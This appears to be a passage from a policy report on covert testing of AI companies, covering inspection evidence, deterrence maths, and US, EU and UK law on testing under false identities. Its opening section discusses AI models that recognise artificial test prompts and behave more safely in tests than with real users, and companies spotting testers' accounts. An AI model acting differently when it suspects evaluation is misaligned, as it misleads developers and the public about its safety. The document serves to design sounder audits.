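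Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. A model might write that a scenario looks artificial and then refuse exactly as it would have refused a real criminal. But if it refuses only because the scenario looks like a test, its refusal rate will be higher in testing than in real use, and both the developer and the public could think it is safer than it is.

Hiding the tester's identity does little to prevent this, because the clues may be in the prompt. Volkswagen's software could not identify the driver. If the West Virginia engineers had rented a laboratory under a false name and run the official test in secret, the cars would have passed. The engineers found the problem because their driving differed from the official test. Similarly, a multiple-choice question from a famous benchmark looks like a test no matter which account sends it. So does a contrived story,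 such as one in which an AI assistant finds an unlocked safe, a written confession and an invitation to commit blackmail within three emails.

Comparing accounts can't detect this either. If the prompts look artificial, the model will recognise them as tests on both kinds of account and behave equally well on both. The tester would find no gap and might wrongly conclude that ordinary users get the same protection.

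More natural prompts should help. A tester can make spelling mistakes, leave out details and change the subject, like real people do. The tester can also write each message in response to the last answer, as GAO's investigators did with the four chatbots. To check the result, the tester can mix 100 invented conversations with 100 real ones and ask a model to pick out the tests. If it is right about half the time, which is no better than guessing, the invented conversations are probably realistic enough, but if it is right 90% of the time, they need more work. Ideally, the tester would use the model under test for this check, since another model might miss clues that the tested model would detect.

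Realistic tests also reduce the benefit of evasion. Volkswagen's cars ran cleanly whenever the software could not rule out a test. If official tests had looked like everyday driving, the cars would have had to run cleanly nearly all the time, and cheating would have gained the company very little. Similarly, a model that behaves well whenever it might be in a test will behave well with most users if it can't tell them from testers.

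Developers can go further and use real conversations. They remove personal details, cut a conversation off just before the model's answer and let a new model continue it. The prompts are realistic because real users wrote them. This method works less well for AI agents, because the developer would have to recreate the files and websites they act on, and a poor imitation could reveal that the agent is being tested. It is also inefficient for rare dangers. If one conversation in 10,000 contained a request for help with an attack, a developer would need a million conversations to find a hundred such requests.

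Records of a model's past interactions with real users avoid the problem, since there was no test for the model to recognise. They can also reveal kinds of misbehaviour that no tester had thought of. But a regulator would normally have to get the records from the company, which could leave some out. Volunteers could instead donate their own chats, which would give the regulator an independent sample but would probably include few from people planning bombings.

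### What a company can hide from any tester

A company determined to cheat could try to recognise the undercover accounts as well as the declared ones. Suppose it spots a share *r* of the tester's requests and answers those safely. If the true failure rate is *f*, the tester will measure only (1 − *r*) × *f*. A measured rate of 1% could mean that the company spots no tests and fails 1% of the time, or that it spots 90% of them and fails ordinary users 10% of the time. Without knowing *r*, the tester can treat the measured rate only as a minimum for *f*, apart from sampling error.

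Ten thousand requests from accounts that the company has recognised are no more informative than ten. It is better to spread the tests over unrelated accounts, payment cards and internet connections, so that the company can't find all of them by spotting one.

*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot et al., 2024) studies a related problem mathematically, in which a company must keep every answer its model gave an auditor but may change the model's other answers. A very simple model can't change much without contradicting the audited answers, so an auditor can limit those changes by choosing questions well. A model flexible enough to fit any data can keep all the audited answers and still behave differently on everything else. The paper proves that when an auditor wants to estimate a property of this kind of model, such as whether it treats two groups equally, no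 strategy for choosing questions does better than picking them at random.

The proof concerns simpler systems than chatbots, such as software that accepts or rejects applicants. But large language models are also extremely flexible, so a similar limit probably applies to estimates of their average behaviour. Clever prompts are still very useful for the different task of finding a single failure.

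*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) argues that secret knowledge can help an auditor. If the auditor already knows the right answers to some questions, a company that distorts its answers to look fair risks getting those questions wrong. This fails when the auditor takes the questions from a public dataset, because the company can look up the answers too. Chatbot testers also face the problem that every prompt ends up in the company's logs. Once the company identifies the tester's account, those prompts are no longer secret, and the next test needs new ones.

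## Whether withholding notice makes inspections find more

Covert testing is worth the trouble only if the organisation would have done better had it known about the test. Studies disagree about how much difference notice makes to what inspections find. Most of them compare announced with unannounced inspections, so they measure the effect of surprise but not the effect of inspectors using a false identity.

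### A surprise visit three months early

In the best-designed comparison, withholding notice had almost no effect on what inspectors found. Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017), in *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys*, invited all 30 of Denmark's public hospitals to take part in a trial. Of the 23 that agreed, they randomly assigned 12 to an unannounced visit and 11 to an announced one. At each hospital, a nurse and a doctor spent two days checking up to 113 indicators on matters such as identifying patients and responding to test results.

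The trial kept the unannounced inspections secret by misleading hospitals about the timing. Each hospital received a date for a meeting between its managers and the inspectors, and was led to expect the inspection two days before the meeting. The inspectors came when expected to the 11 hospitals with announced visits, but arrived about three months early at the other 12.

The inspectors made 16,202 assessments. Hospitals fell short in 4.0% of those made on surprise visits and 3.5% of those made on announced visits. After adjusting for differences between the indicators, the rate was 0.6 percentage points higher on surprise visits, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 points lower to 2.5 points higher. The researchers had planned for a rise from 5% to 10%, and the result rules out an effect that large.

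It does not rule out a smaller effect that would still matter. A rise of 2.5 points, from 3.5% to 6%, would mean that surprise inspections find about 70% more shortcomings. The 16,202 assessments also came from only 23 hospitals, so they were not independent.

The hospitals also had little reason to prepare when given notice, because everyone had agreed that the results would stay private and would not affect accreditation. Ehlers and colleagues acknowledge that managers who expected a visit may have done nothing to prepare for it. The trial is therefore good evidence that notice makes little difference when the stakes are low, but a developer that expects a damaging public report has much more reason to prepare.

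By contrast, in an earlier Australian pilot that Ehlers and colleagues also discuss, more organisations would have missed the accreditation threshold if inspectors had come at short notice. Australia ran another trial in 2017 and then made short-notice assessment mandatory for all its hospitals, according to *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety*. Short notice there can mean 48 hours.

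### Drug factories with a weekend to prepare

A bad inspection could shut an Indian drug factory out of the American market. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally inspects American factories without warning, but it used to give foreign ones weeks or months of notice. From January 2014 to August 2015, the FDA cut the notice in India to one business day or less, according to GAO.

Eban (2019), a journalist who spent a decade investigating makers of generic drugs, describes the first of these visits. The FDA planned to inspect a factory owned by Ranbaxy, which had pleaded guilty the year before to seven felonies over false quality data. The visit was set for a Monday, but an FDA official feared a leak and moved it to Sunday. The investigators found dozens of workers backdating records for the next day's inspection, and a notebook listing the documents they still had to forge. At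 another factory, the paperwork for sterility tests was perfect, but the samples did not exist. One FDA investigator said manufacturers could do a great deal to prepare in a single weekend.

During the programme, the share of inspections that ended in the FDA's most serious finding rose by almost 60%. Surprise may not explain the whole increase, because the FDA did not assign factories to the two kinds of inspection at random. It also stopped letting companies arrange the investigators' travel, which had included golf outings and trips to the Taj Mahal. That change may have made investigators stricter regardless of the notice. The notebook is better evidence than the 60% increase because it shows directly what one factory was doing with its notice.

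The Danish and Indian results conflict less than they seem to. A 60% increase, as reported in India, would have raised shortcomings in Danish hospitals from 3.5% to 5.6%. That difference of 2.1 percentage points is inside the Danish trial's confidence interval, so the trial doesn't rule out an effect of that size. The two studies counted different things, though, so this doesn't mean that surprise had the same effect in both countries.

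The FDA ended the programme in 2015. Eban says it gave no explanation at the time, and she points to political pressure to approve more cheap drugs. GAO later reported that the FDA's reasons included the lack of a sufficient protocol and of criteria for evaluating the results.

The FDA has planned its current pilot in India and China more carefully. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024) describes a plan for about 250 inspections with at least eight weeks' notice and about 250 with 72 hours or less, sometimes under an hour. By May 2024 the FDA had started 110 of the short-notice inspections and 32 of those with at least eight weeks' notice. It expected the final evaluation to take several more years.

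For safety, the FDA sends two investigators to each unannounced inspection in the pilot, whereas most of its past inspections had only one. If it still sends only one to announced inspections, it won't be able to tell whether investigators found the extra faults because of the surprise or because there were two of them.

Even the full pilot could miss an important effect. Suppose announced inspections produce the most serious finding 10% of the time and unannounced ones 16%. The average, 13%, is about the rate in India in fiscal year 2024, according to figures from RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals. With 250 inspections of each kind, the FDA would have only about an even chance of getting a statistically significant result.

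In May 2025, without waiting for the evaluation, the FDA announced that it would expand unannounced inspections of foreign factories. It cited no results from the pilot, and argued mainly that giving notice to foreign companies but not American ones was a "double standard". It added that it had found serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad as in the US, even though the foreign factories had notice. Weeks of preparation evidently don't hide everything, but foreign factories may simply have more faults, so we can't tell from this comparison how many more a surprise visit would find.

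### Careful while the inspectors are there

An unannounced inspection stops being a surprise soon after the inspectors arrive. American hospitals have had unannounced accreditation visits since 2006, and Miller's *Under Scrutiny* describes a study of what happens to patients during them. Using Medicare admissions at 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012, Michael Barnett, Anupam Jena and a colleague compared patients admitted during an inspection week with those admitted in the three weeks before or after.

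Of the patients admitted during inspection weeks, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the surrounding weeks. After adjusting for differences between the patients, the estimated reduction was about one death per 800 admissions, though the confidence interval extended nearly to zero. At major teaching hospitals, the risk of death fell by almost 6%. The improvement disappeared soon after the inspectors left.

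The researchers found no change in hospital-acquired infections or most other safety measures that inspectors focus on. They suggest that doctors and nurses were more attentive because somebody was watching. If so, an inspector who spends a week at a hospital sees slightly better care than patients normally get, even if nobody hides anything.

This study can't show whether withholding notice helps, because all the visits were unannounced. But it suggests that a surprise visit can change the behaviour it is meant to check, a problem that covert tests avoid. An assessor embedded in an AI company for months presumably affects staff differently than a week-long inspection does. People may get used to the assessor and return to their old habits, or they may stay careful, which would be better still.

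The closest comparison to covert testing is a study of ticket inspections on Swiss buses. *Visible or Covert?* (Wallimann, Brütsch and Huber, 2026) analysed 178,686 inspections at PostAuto, the country's largest regional bus operator. Inspectors in uniform caught 0.156 fewer fare evaders per hour than inspectors in ordinary clothes, a reduction of about 26% relative to the average. Because PostAuto had not assigned uniforms at random, the study adjusted for differences between bus lines, such as how many residents had travel passes, but it may have missed something that affected both the choice of clothing and the number of evaders.

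A fare dodger who sees an inspector's uniform may be able to get off or buy a ticket on a phone within seconds, so even very short notice helps them avoid being caught. Forging a factory's records takes a weekend or longer. Changing how a whole hospital treats its patients can take months, and a hospital that does so has improved its care rather than hidden a fault. Notice therefore weakens an inspection most when a fault is quick to hide and the organisation has a strong reason to hide it.

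### What an AI developer could hide in a week

AI companies have faults of all these kinds. The times below are rough guesses, but they differ enough to affect the choice of test.

| Fault | Time needed to hide or repair it | Least secretive test likely to find it |
|---|---|---|
| A content filter set too loosely | Minutes | Covert test |
| Too few people reading safety alerts | Days, by borrowing staff from other teams | Unannounced inspection |
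| Missing records of safety reviews | Days, by writing them late | Unannounced inspection, or a check of file histories |
| A network in which one stolen password leads to the model weights | Months | Announced inspection |

An unannounced inspection is too slow to catch the filter at its usual setting, because the company could tighten it while the inspectors were still at reception and loosen it after they left. A covert tester with an ordinary account would see the setting that customers get.

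An unannounced inspection is probably enough to reveal the staffing gap. A company can't hire and train five people the same day, although those on duty may read the alerts more carefully than usual. With a week's notice, it could move engineers from other projects and clear the backlog, so the inspector would find a well-staffed team with no unread alerts.

Weak network design is the hardest of these faults to hide. A company could change some passwords in a week, but separating systems that have become interconnected over several years would take much longer. An assessor could therefore announce an inspection of the design months ahead and still find the weakness. Advance notice could, however, distort a test of whether security staff would notice an intruder, which is why European bank tests keep those staff uninformed.

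Some evidence is also easier for a company to prepare than other evidence. Charnock and colleagues divide the evidence embedded assessors can gather into infrastructure access, staff conversations, and documents, and recommend checking each against the others. Documents are the easiest to improve before a visit, as the Ranbaxy workers knew. Managers can also coach employees before interviews, but the employees' answers may still differ from one another. If a review supposedly took place in March but the system has no file from before November, the assessor has good reason to ask more questions.

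Some repairs that a company makes before an announced inspection will last, so notice can do some good. To check whether they last, a regulator could announce an inspection, let the company make repairs beforehand, and run a covert test two months after the visit. If a filter that worked during the inspection fails in the covert test, the company probably tightened it only for the visit.

### How often a regulator would have to test

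A covert test can also prevent faults if companies fear failing it. In the bus study, some passengers may have avoided being caught because they saw the inspectors' uniforms and bought a ticket. Wallimann and colleagues therefore distinguish deterring fare evasion from detecting it. A covert tester can't deter anyone by being seen, so the regulator has to announce that it runs covert tests while keeping the dates and the accounts it uses secret.

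Economists analyse this as an inspection game, in which the company decides whether to cut corners and the regulator decides how often to test. Suppose cutting corners saves the company an amount *c* each year. The regulator tests the company in a given year with probability *q*, the test detects the fault with probability *d*, and a company that gets caught pays a penalty *F*. The company's expected penalty is *q* × *d* × *F*, so if it cares only about money, it will comply when

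*q* × *d* × *F* > *c*

Say the company saves $2 million a year on a safeguard that consequently fails 5% of the time, and the penalty is $50 million. A test of twenty independent requests has a 64% chance of finding at least one failure, so *d* is 0.64. The regulator then needs

*q* > 2 / (0.64 × 50) = 6.25%

or about one test every 16 years. The company has to believe that the tests will happen and that it will really have to pay.

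This calculation can fail if the company has advance notice. Suppose the regulator announces its inspections, and the company can hide the fault each time for $500,000. Even with an inspection every year, hiding the fault costs $1.5 million a year less than fixing it. Raising the penalty to $500 million would make no difference, because the company would never have to pay it.

The formula also assumes that a company that complies never pays the penalty, which is too optimistic for AI because even good safeguards sometimes fail. If a careful company's safeguard fails 1% of the time, twenty test requests have an 18% chance of exposing at least one failure. Being careful then reduces the chance of a penalty only from 64% to 18%, so the regulator has to test more often to make compliance worth the expense.

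| Requests per test | Chance of catching the careless company (5% failure rate) | Chance of catching the careful company (1%) | *q* needed if only the careless company can be fined | *q* needed if any failure brings the fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 80% | Over 100%, so impossible |
| 20 | 64% | 18% | 6.25% | 8.7% |
| 59 | 95% | 45% | 4.2% | 7.9% |
| 299 | Nearly 100% | 95% | 4.0% | 81% |

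If any failure brings a fine, a very thorough test is a poor deterrent, because it catches nearly everyone and being careful does little to reduce a company's chance of being fined. Basing fines on the failure rate solves this. If the regulator sent 300 requests and fined only companies that failed more than 3% of them, it would catch the careless company more than nine times in ten and the careful one about once in a thousand.

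Bus companies must accept a small *q* because they have millions of passengers. Only a handful of companies develop the most capable AI models, so a regulator could test every one of them every year. If *q* were 100% and only the careless company were fined, twenty requests would deter that company as long as the fine was more than about $3.1 million. The harder problems would be designing a test that finds the fault and getting the legal power to impose the fine.

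GAO's tests carry no penalty, so *F* is zero and the expected penalty is zero however often GAO tests. This may help explain why some of the agencies it tested failed again. Bad publicity can act as a penalty, but GAO weakened this in its chatbot test by not saying which company got which result.

More frequent inspections can also miss the worst offenders when inspectors don't choose their targets well. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, worked with an environmental regulator in India to increase inspections at a randomly chosen group of factories. These factories became more than twice as likely to be inspected and cited for violations, but the regulator was no more likely to identify the extreme polluters. When inspectors chose where to go, they were more likely to pick the worst factories. A regulator of AI companies should likewise keep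 some of its tests for cases where it has reason for suspicion, such as an employee's complaint, instead of spreading them all evenly.

The regulator also has to keep testing even when it finds nothing. If the threat of tests makes every company comply, the tests will look like a waste of money, and a legislature may cut the budget. Companies that notice the cut can go back to saving the $2 million. Tests don't have to follow a regular schedule to prevent this. An FDA official quoted by RAPS said the agency had been unable to make routine inspections every two years, but told manufacturers that "at some point, we will come".

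## The law and ethics of deceiving the company under test

A regulator that covertly tested every leading AI developer once a year would have to lie to each of them, using false names, birth dates and reasons for asking. Some public bodies have a clear legal right to do this, but the researchers, journalists and campaigners who have run most of the covert tests of chatbots so far usually don't.

### Testers in the United States

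GAO's investigators have authority to run undercover operations, according to its Office of Inspector General. They needed little extra power to test the four chatbots, because they bought subscriptions available to anyone. But after a test, GAO can't fine a company, and its legal right to demand records applies mainly to federal agencies. GAO interviewed officials from all four AI companies, but the companies could largely decide what to tell it.

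Agencies with criminal investigators have more freedom. Michael Davidson and Neal Swartz, two government lawyers, reviewed the rules in *The Journal of Public Inquiry* (2012), published by the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency. They found that courts and other bodies had given agencies "an extraordinary amount of leeway". Most of the limits they describe concern money. An agency that receives money undercover must normally hand it to the Treasury unless a statute lets it keep the proceeds, as statutes do for the FBI and the IRS. If a federal tester reported a flaw under a persona and won a company's reward, the agency probably couldn't spend the reward on more tests. GAO, which also issues opinions on how agencies may spend their budgets, has let the FBI buy insurance for its front companies to make them look like normal businesses. By the same reasoning, an agency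 could presumably pay for a business subscription to make an invented company believable.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against companies that mislead consumers, has long used covert shoppers. In a survey it published in 2013, shops sold video games rated for ages 17 and over to 13% of the younger teenagers it sent in alone. A developer that advertises a safeguard it doesn't have could also be misleading consumers, so the FTC could plausibly test AI companies covertly.

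Private testers' legal position is strongest in housing. In Havens Realty v. Coleman (1982), a Virginia property company had told a black tester that it had no apartments available and told a white tester that it did. The Supreme Court ruled that the black tester could sue, even though she had never wanted an apartment and may have expected the lie. The Fair Housing Act gives "any person" a right to truthful information about available housing, so the lie itself injured her. The white tester had no such claim because the company had told him the truth.

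AI testers can't easily use this argument, because no comparable federal law gives everyone a right to accurate information about a chatbot's safeguards. The court also hasn't settled whether testers can sue under other laws. In 2023 it agreed to decide whether a disabled woman could sue hotels she had no plans to visit for leaving accessibility details off their websites, but it dismissed the case as moot. Congress could help AI testers by creating a statutory right to truthful safety information, as it did for housing.

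Posing as an employee is riskier than posing as a customer. In the 1990s, two ABC reporters used false work histories to get jobs at the supermarket chain Food Lion and secretly filmed how it handled food. A jury awarded the company more than $5.5 million. An appeals court reduced the award to $2 but upheld the findings that the reporters had trespassed and been disloyal to their employer. A tester who took a job at an AI company to examine its security would face the same claims and would probably be bound by a confidentiality agreement.

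### Cover identities in European law

The clearest power to test under a false identity is in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), which governs how national authorities check products on the market. Article 14 requires member states to give these authorities the power to acquire product samples, "including under a cover identity", and to inspect and reverse-engineer them. It also gives them a separate power to make unannounced inspections.

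The authorities must use these powers in proportion to the harm at stake, and a member state may require them to get a court's approval first. Evidence gathered by an authority in one member state can be used in an investigation in another without further formalities. Member states may also let their authorities recover the cost of testing from a company whose product breaks the rules.

The EU's AI Act applies this regulation to AI systems, and Article 74 adds that authorities may use the powers of unannounced inspection and covert sampling remotely. The regulation was written with physical products such as toasters and toys in mind. For a chatbot, the natural equivalent of buying a sample is opening an account, and the word "remotely" makes it much easier to argue that the sampling power covers this.

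The law is less clear for general-purpose models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. The European Commission's AI Office supervises these models, and Article 92 of the AI Act lets it evaluate one when the company's documents are not enough or when it is investigating a serious risk. To do this, the Commission sends the company a request for access that states the legal basis, purpose, deadline and possible fines, so the company knows that it is being tested.

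Article 92 of the EU AI Act doesn't mention cover identities. Article 94 gives the makers of general-purpose models the procedural rights in the EU's product regulation, such as the right to a hearing. That regulation also lets authorities buy samples covertly, but nothing in this part of the Act gives the AI Office the same power. Article 92 is probably best read as not including it.

However, when the same company makes both a general-purpose model and the product built on it, Article 75 gives the AI Office all the powers of a market surveillance authority over the product.

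| What the EU wants to test | Who tests it | Power to use a cover identity |
|---|---|---|
| An AI product in general | National authority | Yes |
| A product such as ChatGPT, whose maker also built the model | AI Office | Yes, through Article 75 |
| The general-purpose model itself | AI Office, under Article 92 | Not mentioned |

The AI Office could therefore open an account under a false name to check whether ChatGPT meets the Act's rules for products. But the duty to reduce the most serious risks, such as help with weapons, falls under the Act's rules for models. Officials checking compliance with that duty could still read a chatbot's answers as any user can. If they used a false name, though, the company could challenge a resulting fine by arguing that they had no legal power to deceive it.

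The Commission's powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2026. The 2026 amendments to the Act postponed most duties for high-risk products until December 2027 or later. For now, a covert tester of products can mainly check compliance with the Act's bans on certain practices and its transparency rules. The Commission proposed the amendments partly to strengthen the AI Office's role in supervising products built on the same company's model, so they are not a sign that it is moving away from the Article 75 route.

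### Britain's bank customers and image generators

British financial regulators have sent false customers to banks for years, and the Financial Conduct Authority's handbook warns firms that the regulator may do so. In early 2013 its predecessor published the results of 231 visits in which false customers asked six large firms for investment advice. The advice was unsuitable in 11% of the visits, and in another 15% the adviser had not gathered enough information to know whether it was suitable. Banks accept the handbook as part of getting the licence they need, but AI developers have no such licence, so a regulator would need another source of authority to test them this way.

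Britain has also started to deal with the problem that a test's output may itself be illegal, which using a false name can't solve. *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a government factsheet, confirms that making or possessing child sexual abuse images is a crime even when AI generated them. A tester who asks an image generator for one commits a crime if the safeguard fails. The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* says the law blocked developers from testing their own models this way or exposed them to significant legal risk, so they could not tell when their safeguards failed. A minister told the House of Lords in November 2025 that public safety organisations faced "significant legal jeopardy" too, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025).

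Section 111 of the Act, in force since 29 June 2026, lets the Secretary of State create a defence for authorised testers to many offences involving child abuse images, extreme pornography and sexual images of adults made without their consent. Before anyone can be authorised, ministers must write regulations and both Houses of Parliament must approve them. The regulations can attach conditions to an authorisation, charge fees, and make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. The UK Government wanted the criminal penalty because the material is so sensitive that withdrawing permission may not be a strong enough sanction.

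The government presented the defence mainly as a way to help developers, but nothing in the section requires the developer to know about a test. Ministers may authorise officials in any department, so they could in principle authorise covert testing. However, the defence would not cover offences under the Computer Misuse Act 1990 or stop a company from enforcing its terms of service.

It also covers only images and other sexual material. A British tester who repeated GAO's bomb scenario could break the Terrorism Act 2000, which makes it a crime to possess, without a reasonable excuse, information likely to be useful to a terrorist. Parliament has since specified that journalism and academic research can count as an excuse, but a court would decide whether a campaign group's test qualified.

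### What stands in everyone else's way

The first obstacle for most outside testers is the company's terms of service. Meta's contractors ignored such terms. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's forbid unsolicited safety testing and attempts to bypass safeguards, and Google's forbid attempts to get around its safety filters. A company can sue someone who breaks its terms, but it would struggle to show that a few hundred prompts cost it much money.

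Companies sometimes sue critics over how they gathered their evidence. X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 for breach of contract, among other things, after the group collected posts from the site for critical reports. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2024 and wrote that the suit was about punishing the group for its speech. The group still had to pay lawyers, and a doctoral student who received the same complaint might have taken the research down.

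A company can also close a tester's account without suing. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers at New York University who were studying its political advertising, which cut off their access to data. A ban shows a covert tester that the company noticed something, but it may also end the test before the tester has learned anything else.

Computer-crime law is less of a threat to covert testers than it used to be. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorised access. Several researchers wanted to create fictitious employers and job seekers on recruitment sites to look for discrimination, and they sued the government because they worried that breaking the sites' terms would break this law. In Sandvig v. Barr (2020), a federal court in Washington, D.C. concluded that breaking a public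 website's terms doesn't by itself violate the statute's ban on unauthorised access. It dismissed the case as moot because the researchers' plans were not a crime under the statute.

The Supreme Court also read the statute narrowly in Van Buren v. United States (2021). A police sergeant in Georgia had searched a licence-plate database in return for money. He had permission to use the database, though not for that purpose, and the court ruled that he had not exceeded his authorised access. The majority compared access to a gate that is either up or down. In a footnote, it left open whether a contract can close the gate or only a technical barrier can.

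A tester who merely gives a false name is fairly safe from federal prosecution. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research, and said that creating fictional accounts on hiring and housing websites does not by itself justify charges. But testing whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice is not obviously security research, and the policy doesn't bind private companies, which can sue under the same act.

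The legal risk rises after the company bans a tester. In Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016), an appeals court held that a company had acted without authorisation when it continued to access Facebook after Facebook told it in writing to stop. A tester who opens a second account after a suspension is closer to that case than to Van Buren. But a tester who obeys the ban can't find out whether it would keep out a real attacker, who would open a second account.

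Copyright law adds a smaller risk. A 1998 US statute prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. In 2024 the Copyright Office recommended against an exemption for research into harmful output from generative AI, reasoning that the researchers' difficulties came mostly from companies' control over their own platforms, which an exemption would not change. That reasoning suggests that prompting a chatbot to produce a harmful answer usually doesn't count as bypassing such measures, but it doesn't give universities a legal guarantee.

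Laws against possessing illegal material are the hardest to work around, because a tester's good intentions may not matter. US law gives people charged with possessing child abuse images a narrow defence if they had fewer than three and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police. A tester who sent fifty prompts to an image generator with weak safeguards could pass that limit within minutes, and the legal risk grows as the safeguards get weaker.

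### Safe harbours that require a name

Researchers have asked companies to remove some of these obstacles voluntarily. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two promises to anyone who tests their models in good faith and follows rules on disclosing flaws. The legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue them, and the technical safe harbour is a promise not to close their accounts. The paper suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could vouch for researchers, so that companies could not favour researchers they liked. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

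A follow-up in 2025, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, added proposals for a standard form for reporting flaws and a centre to pass reports on to every company affected. The centre would help with prompts that work on several chatbots, as GAO's techniques apparently did. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs reward schemes for security researchers, published a safe harbour that AI companies can adopt. Adopters agree to treat good-faith research as authorised and to exempt it from conflicting terms of service.

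The companies have mostly responded by setting up testing programmes. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer some researchers free access and have paid rewards for finding certain failures. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single prompt that could get past its safeguards on ten biology questions. Applicants had to go through vetting and sign a confidentiality agreement. These conditions are reasonable for questions about biological weapons, but they meant OpenAI knew who was testing and could control what they published.

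The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, contains a stronger promise. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who follow certain rules. The rules forbid evaluators to misuse users' data or endanger the public, for example, and normally let the company delay publication by no more than 30 working days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused. But the promise protects only evaluators to whom the company has given access, so it doesn't cover a stranger using a false name.

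Nearly all of these schemes have this limitation. A company can hardly promise to leave a tester's account open without knowing which account it is, and once it knows, the test is no longer covert. An independent body could solve this by keeping a sealed register. Testers would file their names, accounts and plans before they began, and the company would promise in advance not to sue anyone on the register. It would still suspend accounts as usual, since suspensions are part of what the test measures. When the test ended, the body would open the entry to prove that the tester had registered beforehand, which would prevent people from claiming to be researchers only after a company had caught them.

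### Entrapment and safeguards

A company that fails a covert test may complain of entrapment. In American criminal law, entrapment is a defence if the government induced a crime that the defendant was not already disposed to commit. In Jacobson v. United States (1992), government agents wrote to a Nebraska farmer for 26 months under the names of invented organisations before he ordered illegal pornography. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because prosecutors had not shown that he would have done it without the agents' encouragement. In England, the House of Lords explained in R v Looseley (2001) that judges can stop a prosecution if the police did more than give the defendant an ordinary opportunity to break the law.

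Entrapment rules exist because the state should not create a crime in order to punish someone for it. They don't fit a test of a safeguard, because a safeguard is meant to withstand inducement. When GAO's investigators argued with a chatbot for hours, they were doing what the company had to expect from an attacker, so their persistence made the test more realistic.

The companies' complaint becomes stronger if a regulator wants to impose a fine. Courts disagree on whether entrapment can be a defence outside criminal law, for example when a board revokes a licence. Whatever the legal answer, it would be unfair to fine a company because an expert broke a safeguard that the company had described only as protection against casual misuse.

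A tester can record how much pressure each failure took. Suppose 100 personas ask for the same dangerous information. Two get it by asking plainly, 10 more after offering a simple excuse, and another 40 after hours of improvised argument. The failure rate is 2%, 12% or 52%, depending on how much pressure counts as fair. The regulator should use 2% or 12% if the company promised that its model refuses ordinary users, and 52% if it claimed to stop determined attackers.

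### The mystery callers who never called

In 2011 the US Department of Health and Human Services planned a covert test of family doctors to learn whether people with public insurance had more trouble finding a doctor than people with private insurance. Callers posing as new patients would telephone 4,185 practices, 465 in each of nine states. Each practice would get two calls, one from someone claiming to have private insurance and one from someone claiming to have public insurance. About one in nine would then get a third call, in which the caller openly asked the same questions on the department's behalf.

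This design was good because the first two calls would show whether practices treated the two kinds of patient differently, and the third would show whether they told the government the truth about it. A tester can similarly compare a chatbot's answers to known evaluators with its answers to ordinary customers.

The New York Times reported the plan in late June. Doctors objected to government snooping, and some said their offices were too busy to deal with fake patients. Within days the department dropped the plan, saying this was not the time for it.

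The objections seem to have been more about who would do the deceiving than about deception in general. From late 2012, university researchers with private funding made nearly 13,000 calls of the same kind in ten states. When they posed as privately insured patients, they could get an appointment in about 85% of calls, compared with 58% when they posed as patients on Medicaid, the public scheme for people with low incomes. Their study answered much of the department's question without causing a comparable outcry.

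The department also had to announce its covert test beforehand, because the Paperwork Reduction Act normally requires federal agencies to publish a plan and invite comments before they put the same questions to ten or more people. The Act exempts GAO and investigations of particular companies. Another agency's routine covert tests of the whole AI industry might not count as such investigations, so Congress might have to exempt them explicitly.

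### Deceiving people who have not agreed to it

Social scientists have long faced the same ethical questions in audit studies, in which they send invented applicants to employers or landlords to measure discrimination. Under US research rules, an ethics board can waive consent if the risk to people is minimal, the study could not practicably be done without the waiver, and the waiver doesn't harm anyone's rights or welfare. Most covert tests of chatbots should meet this standard easily, because software gives the answers and a company can't feel distress.

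But ethics boards can take too narrow a view of who gets deceived. In 2021 a team led from Princeton University emailed website operators under invented names to ask how they handled requests under privacy laws. The university's board had decided that this was not research on human subjects. But many of the emails reached people who ran small sites alone, some of whom took the questions as a legal threat and contacted lawyers. The lead researcher apologised and promised to delete the data. A tester of an AI company should assume that an employee will read every message, and leave out any threats or upsetting stories that the test doesn't need.

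Companies could also consent to covert testing without knowing the details. Denmark's hospitals agreed to take part in an inspection trial that then misled them about the date. AI developers could agree that covert tests will happen sometime in the next year, perhaps as part of the commitments they have already made to governments. This would remove most of the ethical objection to deceiving management, but not the objection to deceiving employees, who might not hear about the agreement until after the test.

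Junior staff also have the most to lose from a covert test. If a night-shift reviewer misses an alert about a test account, the company can blame the reviewer and leave staffing unchanged, even if the reviewer had 400 alerts to read. Audit studies usually avoid this by reporting on organisations. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious job applications to over 100 large American companies, and later published grades for named companies but not for individual recruiters. A regulator should also report on the company, and withhold employees' names from their managers unless someone has deliberately broken the law.

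A test can also waste police time. If a persona talks convincingly about suicide or a bombing, the company may call the police, who might then be late to a real emergency. Chatbot testers should clear the test with the police beforehand, as the MIT team did with the FBI before ordering influenza DNA. They also need a police contact who can call off a response at any hour, and they should register personas only at addresses they control, so that officers don't force their way into a stranger's home.

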